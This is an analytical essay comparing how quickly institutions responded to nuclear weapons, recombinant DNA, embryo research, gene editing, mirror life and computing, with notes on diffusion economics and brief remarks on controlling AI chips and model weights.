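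In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later 67 per cent liked the idea of the great powers promising never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent wanted the Security Council, which could enforce such a promise, to control the bombs. Support for international control fell among voters and officials after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946.

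Zaidi and Dafoe also find that many of the plan's supporters didn't much want it to succeed. Some officials backed negotiations because they were popular, and hoped the Soviet Union would take the blame when the talks failed. The Secretary of State had set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of the hands of Congress. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. The scientists who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report seem to have wanted the plan to succeed, but they lost control of it once Baruch took over.

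### Was there too little time?

Lack of time does not seem to have been the main problem. The talks over Baruch's plan ran for about six and a half months, and the first Soviet nuclear test came two years and eight months after the vote on it. Diplomats spent part of the time between the vote and the test on a debate that nobody expected to produce an agreement.

The two governments wanted incompatible things. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, so the Department of Energy's history isn't quite right that neither side showed any inclination to move. But a better-sounding proposal also helped him embarrass the Americans, and a Soviet diplomat had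 privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted no outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans would not surrender theirs while large Soviet armies stood in Europe and their own were going home.

Goodwill could not easily have solved the problem of inspection. Any search thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed to the US Air Force where the Soviet plants were, at a time when some American generals favoured bombing them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough causes of failure, and that more orderly policymaking would probably not have saved it.

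Even so, haste may have done some damage. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied heavily on denatured fuel, which other scientists criticized as impractical within weeks and which has never worked as intended. A few years of open discussion would probably have exposed the mistake. The best chance to prevent an arms race may also have come before Hiroshima. Ord thinks the United States had little to lose by following Bohr's advice, since Soviet spies already had the secrets, though he is unsure that it would have prevented an arms race. In 1944 the Soviet project was still small, but the Allies were fighting Germany and had strong reasons not to slow down.

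More time might have produced a better plan, but I doubt it would have made both governments willing to accept one. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have made a difference if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945, the two powers had competed less over Europe and Asia, or they had been roughly equal in military strength. They did eventually reach rough military equality, after both had built thousands of nuclear weapons.

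### The slow spread

Controls on the spread of the bomb had much longer to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, to promote civil nuclear power and check that countries did not divert its materials to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear-armed states, which promised to pursue disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the agency's inspections, in return for access to civil technology.

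By then, thirty-one years had passed since scientists' first warning. The response was extremely slow, and it worked tolerably well only because the weapon also spread slowly.

| End of | Nuclear-armed states | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1959 | 3 | Britain |
| 1969 | 6 | France, China, Israel |
| 1979 | 7 | India |
| 1989 | 9 | Pakistan, South Africa |
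| 1999 | 8 | South Africa dismantled its weapons |
| 2009 | 9 | North Korea |
| Today | 9 | None |

The dates for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa are estimates because none of them announced its first weapon. The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia after the Soviet Union broke up.

Ideas about the bomb travelled fast, so the difficulty of getting fissile material must have held it back. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form needed for a uranium bomb, and because its two main forms are chemically identical, separating them took vast plants. The site that did most of this work consumed about 60 per cent of the American bomb project's wartime budget, compared with 8 per cent for all the scientific research. Plutonium is easier to separate, but a country has to make it in a reactor first, and the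 American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium. Although British scientists had helped to design the first bombs, Britain did not test its own until 1952. The Soviet Union was so short of uranium that the ore its troops found in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

Large nuclear plants are also hard to hide and easy to count, which made inspection feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely tracks nuclear material from one site to the next, a practice close to the bookkeeping that the Franck Report suggested in 1945.

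Civil nuclear power spread over decades as well. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to a power grid in 1954. The world had about 15 power reactors in 1960, about 245 in 1980 and more than 400 by 1990, and the total has changed little since. About thirty countries run them. The controls had to keep up with this growth because a civil programme can supply material for weapons. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. After the test, the main exporters agreed on stricter rules.

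Scarcity doesn't explain everything. Some countries that could have built the bomb chose not to because an ally promised to defend them. One argument in the literature that Hatz reviews is that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. It required far less of them than Baruch's failed plan, because it let them keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

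Enriching uranium has also become easier. The wartime programmes gave up on centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the uranium as a gas, but small teams made them work soon afterwards with existing engineering. Centrifuges were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company, and Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

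### When the product is easy to copy

Nuclear weapons gave governments decades to respond because every new owner had to repeat most of the heavy industrial work. A state that stole a complete set of bomb designs in 1946 would still have needed years to produce the fissile material. A technology that people can copy, such as a computer program, may need just as much effort the first time but almost none the second, because the copy is already a working product.

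Training the most advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium. The comparison is limited because chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect. Also, once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people can run it without repeating the training. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent to this. Controls on chips could give governments time before a model exists, but much less after somebody has released or stolen it.

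Based on the spies' success, Ord expects important ideas to leak within two months to two years, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. That would leave a leading AI developer very little time to stop and work on safety, so he argues that safety work has to happen alongside the development of the technology.

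## How much time has biotechnology left for rules and debate?

The atomic bomb spread slowly because each new owner had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. Living things copy themselves, so a dangerous organism could spread without factories. Biologists have nevertheless had time to respond to several new technologies, and in one case they stopped work before anyone was hurt. The table compares four cases, dating each rule from when people began to follow it or a state could enforce it.

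| Technology | Early warning | Capability | Rule in force | Warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (United States) | 1971 | 1972 to 1973 | Voluntary pause 1974, guidelines 1976 | 3 to 5 years |
| Human embryos outside the body (Britain) | 1969 | 1978 | Licensing by law, 1991 | 22 years |
| Gene-edited babies (China) | 2015 | 2018 | Criminal law, 2021 | 6 years |
| Mirror life | 2024 | Not yet | No binding worldwide rule | 2 years so far |

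### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and another biologist rang Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. His laboratory published the first recombinant molecules in 1972 but did not put them into bacteria. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, which made such experiments possible for many more laboratories. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) argues that the work of Mertz and a fellow student, John Morrow, caused both fear and excitement.

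Scientists who heard about the new method at a conference that summer wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking everyone to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, but everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

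About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the precautions matched the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and air filters, and a biological one for riskier experiments, which would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had such a strain, and making one took about a year, so part of the pause lasted well beyond the conference.

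In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines, 23 months after the letter and less than three years after Boyer and Cohen published their method. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments, including cloning genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

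The scientists gave up fairly little by complying. The moratorium covered only some experiments and looked temporary, since the letter had promised a conference. Some of the people best placed to do the forbidden work had signed the letter. There was also little profit to lose. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) states that the new techniques had no practical application yet, though important ones were expected. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, and many feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they wrote none. After 1976, a university that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH money.

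The conference had a narrow purpose, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as managing the risk of researchers unintentionally creating dangerous organisms. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. A voluntary pause among academics could not stop the Soviet Union, which was then setting up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to use the new genetics to make pathogens more dangerous.

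The public was largely absent as well. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the participants an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. The following summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to review them. After several months, the panel let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Involving the public from the start would have taken longer, but the Cambridge case gives little reason to think it would have wrecked the science.

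Some participants later thought they had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years because the feared accidents had not happened. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop quickly, but much weaker evidence that stopping averted a disaster, since the experiments seem to have been safer than Berg's group feared.

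### Years to argue about embryos

Robert Edwards and his colleagues in Britain reported fertilising human eggs in a laboratory in 1969. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in July 1978. The British government waited another four years before asking a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow.

The Warnock report, published in July 1984, recommended a licensing authority for fertility clinics and embryo research, and a criminal penalty for keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about 14 days a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some members thought it hard to regard it as a single individual. Others would not have accepted this argument on its own, and three opposed any embryo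 research. The 14-day limit was a compromise, and it was practical because inspectors could check it by counting days.

Parliament did not accept it straight away. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but opponents delayed the bill until it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body set up a voluntary licensing scheme that year. Ministers consulted, published proposals and consulted again. In April 1990 the Commons backed research by 364 to 193. Scientists had campaigned hard in the meantime, and they could point to a new benefit, since doctors could now test embryos for some inherited diseases before implanting them. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the new authority began issuing licences in August 1991.

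The law covered IVF (in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory fertility treatment) only after thousands of children had been born through it. The delay did no serious harm, because the treatment turned out to be reasonably safe and doctors could adjust their practice as they went. Most of the disagreement was about the moral status of the embryo, and a few more years of debate did not make that problem worse.

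The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab came very early. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anywhere near two weeks. Two teams reached about 13 days in 2016, then stopped because of the rule. The limit had hardly restricted researchers for 32 years, which may be why so many countries adopted it. It came under pressure once it began to prevent experiments that scientists were able to do, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its blanket ban on growing embryos past 14 days.

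The Act also barred clinics and laboratories from altering the genes of an embryo's cells, although there was no practical way to do so yet. Parliament later relaxed this for research but not for pregnancies. Britain therefore had an enforceable rule against gene-edited babies more than twenty years before the technology that made them possible.

### Why the norms on gene editing did not hold

That technology was CRISPR, which uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the method in June 2012. Within months other laboratories had it working in human cells. Earlier gene-editing tools needed a new protein for each target, but CRISPR needed only a new piece of RNA, which was cheap to order.

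Warnings followed quickly. In early 2015 several groups of scientists called for a halt to attempts to make gene-edited babies, and in April a Chinese team reported editing nonviable human embryos. That October a bioethics panel of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, called for a moratorium on heritable editing until there had been wider public debate (UN News, 2015). In December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing until scientists had dealt with the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.

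In November 2018, just under three years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which many strains of HIV need to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a simple way to keep fathers from passing it on. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and in one twin they affected only one of the two copies of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019.

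He Jiankui certainly broke some clear rules. According to the Chinese court that jailed him for three years, he had forged ethics papers. But the international norm was vaguer than the common account of a rogue scientist suggests. It forbade edited pregnancies until two conditions were met, but gave no one the job of deciding when that was. A 2017 report by the US National Academies said that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight. He cited the report as support, although his project plainly did not meet its conditions. Chinese regulations from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no serious penalty.

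A handful of scientists in the United States knew what he was planning or had heard about the pregnancy. Some told him not to do it, but none of the group warned the public. In 1974 the people who wanted to hold back led a small field, and their colleagues would have noticed anyone who went ahead. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, every large city had fertility clinics, and an ambitious man in his thirties had good reason to think that being first would make him famous.

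In March 2021, more than two years after the announcement, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Still, the norm has done some good. No further births are publicly known, and a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not go ahead. A norm that nearly everyone obeys may be adequate when each violation harms a few people, but it would be a poor defence against an organism that could spread by itself.

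### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

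In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Living things recognise each other largely by the shape of their molecules, so viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Human, animal and plant immune systems might barely react to it. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader, and they do not reliably prompt the body to make antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep growing.

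Mirror bacteria could not easily use ordinary sugar, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* grows well on those alone. The group could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Several of the scientists had previously hoped to create such an organism, and most initially doubted that it could be a serious danger. Their warning is more credible because they had little professional incentive to reach that conclusion.

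Much of this remains extrapolation. Experts convened by the British government in January 2025 said that the mismatch might also stop a mirror bacterium from harming its host, and that nobody knows how the two effects would balance. They thought some existing antibiotics would work, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). The World Health Organization is less hopeful and expects only a few drugs to be useful, according to its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Both accept that medicines could not protect whole ecosystems. Some of the worst possibilities cannot be confirmed without making the organism, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

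#### How long is the window?

Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was likely at least a decade away and would take large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to thirty years. The British experts leaned towards "at least decades", but allowed that a breakthrough could shorten this.

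The most likely route is to build an ordinary living bacterium from non-living chemicals, which nobody has done, and then make mirror versions of all its parts. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA more than a thousand units long. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is progress on the first step, though it is neither mirrored nor properly alive. The Straits Times article also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in January that AI more powerful than today's could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. The estimates of a decade or more could therefore be out of date well before a decade has passed.

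If the lower estimate is right, the window lasts until about the end of 2034. A response as fast as the one to recombinant DNA, which took five years from the first warning to guidelines, would be ready in 2029. A response as slow as British embryo law would arrive in 2046, around the middle of RAND's range and possibly too late.

#### What institutions have done

Scientists met at Asilomar again in February 2025, fifty years after the first conference, and signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. In June the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger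 in the mirror* quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on red lines. Its *Mirror Life* also warned that continued progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, so more people might attempt it.

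The strongest measure so far came in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal research money for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

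The policy has large gaps. It states that stopping the same research at every American organisation would take a further law. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even when it involves designing new organisms, and no treaty binds other countries. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments. Events in the 1970s followed roughly that order, though the pause then took effect at once.

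Scientists also disagree about where to stop research toward mirror life. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would put no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for medicine. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a laboratory mass-produce mirror proteins. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA. Stopping earlier is safer, because a rule that applies only to the finished organism would leave nearly all the preparatory work legal, but it also restricts more useful research.

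### Which of Asilomar's advantages remain?

In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Mirror life is still in that position, because making it would take rare skills and a lot of money, and no group is known to be trying. But according to BBC Science Focus, some experts worry that progress on mirror molecules and on synthetic cells could together help a terrorist, a rogue state or a merely curious scientist make a mirror cell before very long. Gene editing lost the advantage of being a small field within a few years of its invention.

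Control through public funding has weakened more generally. The 1976 guidelines never bound private companies, which followed them voluntarily. That mattered less when universities did nearly all the work, but companies and wealthy donors can now pay for advanced biology themselves. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study editing human embryos, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless the research showed the method to be safe. Some private funders, including the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refuse to support the creation of mirror organisms, but their policies do not bind other funders.

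Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was already growing while the rules were being written. Stanford applied for a patent on the Boyer-Cohen method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. If the alarm had come five years later, companies and investors would have opposed a moratorium. A living mirror bacterium has no comparable market. Its main proposed use is to make mirror molecules, and WHO thinks that improved chemistry could supply enough of these without it. The molecules themselves do have a market, because they last longer in the body than natural ones. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, so companies have good reasons to develop many of the methods that a mirror organism would also require.

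Early warning is the one advantage that has clearly grown. Berg's letter came after scientists had the technique, and the 2015 summit came after the first experiments on human embryos. Researchers warned about mirror life while large steps were still missing and nobody's company or career depended on completing them.

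## How fast do technologies spread, and did the law keep up with computing?

Nobody has built a mirror organism, so its critics can still hope that nobody will. Lawmakers face a different task with most technologies, which already work and reach more people every year. Since the 1950s, economists have measured how such technologies spread. Computing took about fifty years to spread from a few thousand large machines to most of the world's population. That should have left plenty of time to write rules for it.

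### The S-shaped curve

The standard picture of diffusion comes from American maize. Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, and it yields some 15 to 20 per cent more than the older kinds. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, followed the share of corn land under hybrid seed in 31 states. In state after state the share crept up, then climbed steeply, then levelled off, in the shape of a stretched letter S. He summarised each state's record with a logistic curve:

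P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling where the share settles, a fixes the curve's position in time, and b sets its speed. Growth at any moment depends on both the share already reached and the gap left below the ceiling, so it is slow at each end. Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

The left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, at 10 per cent of the ceiling and ln 9, or about +2.2, at 90 per cent. To climb from one to the other, bt has to grow by 4.4, which takes 4.4/b years. If b is 0.4 a year, that is 11 years. Iowa's b was 1.02, which gives 4.3 years, and Alabama's was 0.51, which gives nearly nine. The formula fits Iowa's record well, since hybrids covered 6 per cent of its corn land in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940.

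At a b of 0.4, the early rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling takes another six years. During that time, most people have little reason to notice the technology or ask for laws about it.

The curve also leaves out the wait before it starts. Donald Jones made hybrid seed practical in 1918 by crossing two hybrids, but Iowa reached 10 per cent adoption only in about 1936 and Georgia in about 1948. The wait in Iowa was four times as long as the climb that followed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, so for many years southern farmers had no suitable seed to buy. A few people saw the change coming, including Henry A. Wallace, later the commerce secretary who criticised Baruch's plan. In March 1925 he told readers of a farm paper that the revolution in corn would arrive within 10 or 15 years. He was right, and he went on to found the first company devoted to hybrid seed.

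Griliches (1960) argues in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that profit explains much of the difference in how fast hybrid corn spread. A 15 per cent increase in yield produces more extra bushels on rich land than on poor land, and more extra dollars on a farm that grows a lot of corn. Even so, almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time. Sociologists had stressed personality, education and social standing. Griliches thought these affected which farmers adopted first but mostly cancelled out across regions. He admitted, though, that poor people were so often on poor corn land that the two explanations were hard to separate.

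The logistic curve has limits as a forecasting tool. Griliches found each ceiling by trying different values until the plotted line looked straight, which works once the spread is nearly over. Near the beginning, very different ceilings can fit the same few points. The curve also counts adopters and ignores how much each uses the technology. That suits corn, because a field either has hybrid seed in it or doesn't, but it means a household with one telephone counts the same as an office with five hundred. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies and found that the logistic pattern disappears once they measure the amount of use.

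### How long a technology takes to reach other countries

Adoption lags have usually been long. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated them for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years from invention to arrival. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Its averages for individual technologies range from almost zero to over a century.

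| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's own results, which give 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G, the only technologies in the sample from after 2000. It is much closer to the average for all the sample's technologies invented since 1950, about 17 years.

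Some of the apparent speed of recent technologies comes from how the researchers measured it. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, when the engineering was finished. Their data also stop in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G. They discarded 43 per cent of their estimates as imprecise or implausible, including estimates that put a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention.

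Still, among technologies invented before 1990, adoption lags shortened by about 60 per cent for each century later a technology was invented. New technologies can also build on older ones. Mobile operators could install 4G on their existing masts and sell it to their existing customers, and generative AI has since spread over phones, computers and networks that people already used.

A country can have a technology for decades and hardly use it. By the estimate in the table, the internet reached the average country in about 1989, yet in 1990 fewer than one person in a thousand was online. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use. Over two centuries, poor countries have narrowed the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in use has widened. In their model, these two trends alone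 would have multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9.

Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the average technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. They seem to use mobile networks more intensively than advanced economies do, with 4G at 135 per cent. But the data for mobile networks count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they are better evidence of coverage than of use.

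### Why use trails invention

Electric motors show why people can own a better technology for years before it does them much good. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if most of the machines were idle. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first electric motor in an American factory to about 1883. In 1899, motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929.

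At first factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. Next they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Putting a motor on every machine and taking the shafts down became common only later. The equipment maker Crocker-Wheeler won many early customers by promising to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent. Grouping the machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product. The larger gains, which owners recognised only later, came from rearranging the factory. Once the shafts were gone, managers could line up machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports of output rising by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Across manufacturing, output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent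 a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent after.

This history became famous because the economist Robert Solow remarked in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos. Only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's explanation that factories were slow to change because it was unprofitable to replace steam-era buildings that still worked. Industry also needed architects and engineers with experience of the new kind of plant, which they could get only by building it.

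David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that computers supplied about 0.5 per cent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. When Solow wrote, computers had therefore spread about as far as factory motors had at the start of the twentieth century. Computers also made new work for their users. David pointed out that writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and somebody to fix the machine.

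Triplett (1999) reviewed several other explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. One was that computers were too small a part of the economy's equipment to make much difference. Another was that official statistics missed improvements in quality, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, as David had expected, but it slowed again after about 2004, whereas electrified factories had kept improving for decades. David's account of the delay seems right to me, but one earlier case was not enough to forecast how large the eventual gain would be.

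David thought a technology of this kind needs, among other things, new skills, new forms of organisation, new kinds of legal property and new regulatory frameworks before it pays off, and that such changes typically take decades. On this view, slow legal change can contribute to slow use as well as being made tolerable by it.

### Fifty years of computing

Computer chips improved at a steady rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast of the rate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has about 104 billion. That is 25.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every 2.1 years. People could see decades ahead that computing would become cheap, but not what they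 would do with it.

Computer use grew more slowly than the chips improved. Ready-made home computers went on sale to the mass market in 1977. The US Census Bureau found that 8 per cent of American homes had a computer in 1984 and 51 per cent in 2000. Assuming a ceiling of 100 per cent of homes, those figures give a b of about 0.15 a year, which means ownership would take about 29 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The bureau's figure reached 89 per cent in 2016, about when the curve would predict, although by then it included smartphones. Businesses adopted computers faster. In a sample cited in The New York Review of Books, about 40 per cent of American businesses were investing in computers in 1977 and more than 80 per cent by the 1990s.

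The internet's technical core dates from 1983 and the public web from 1991. About 7 per cent of the world's people were online in 2000, 29 per cent in 2010 and two thirds in 2023.

### Laws for machines that kept changing

The first fears about computers concerned government files. In the mid-1960s American officials proposed a national data centre that would combine records from many agencies, and Congress held hearings on the danger to privacy. In Sweden, the 1970 census set off a public row about privacy. Parliament passed the Data Act in 1973, the first national data protection law, and set up a Data Inspection Board. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed the board's permission.

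| Rule | In force | Computing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Data Act | 1973 | Large shared machines, with mass-market home computers four years off |
| Council of Europe data convention | 1985 | A computer in roughly one American home in twelve |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1986 | No web until 1991 |
| Section 230 (United States) | 1996 | About 1 per cent of the world online |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 2018 | About half the world online |

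Judging by these dates, the law kept up surprisingly well. Four of the five rules came into force before most people in any country had a computer at home, and Sweden acted within about seven years of the first serious warnings. But lawmakers wrote each rule for the computers they knew. Sweden's case-by-case permission made sense when a register of people needed a machine the size of a room. As computers multiplied, the board could not examine every list of customers or club members, and in 1982 parliament created a simpler procedure for routine registers.

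The law that replaced the Data Act in 1998 still fitted the web badly. Bodil Lindqvist, a church worker in Sweden, made web pages for her parish that mentioned, among other things, a colleague's foot injury. Prosecutors charged her with processing personal data without notifying the authorities. In 2003 the European Court of Justice confirmed that European data law applied to her pages, although its drafters were writing rules for data banks and had not had sites like hers in mind.

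The law's general principles stayed useful for longer than its procedures. Governments began signing the Council of Europe's data protection convention in 1981, and it came into force in 1985 after five had ratified it. It required organisations to collect data fairly and for stated purposes, keep the data accurate, delete them when no longer needed, and let people see and correct their own records. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, contains nearly all of these requirements. It mainly added stronger enforcement, including fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

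The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation came late, replacing a weaker directive passed in 1995, before Google existed. The European Commission proposed the new law in January 2012, but it did not apply until May 2018. Two months earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of it gathered around 2014, while the law was still being negotiated.

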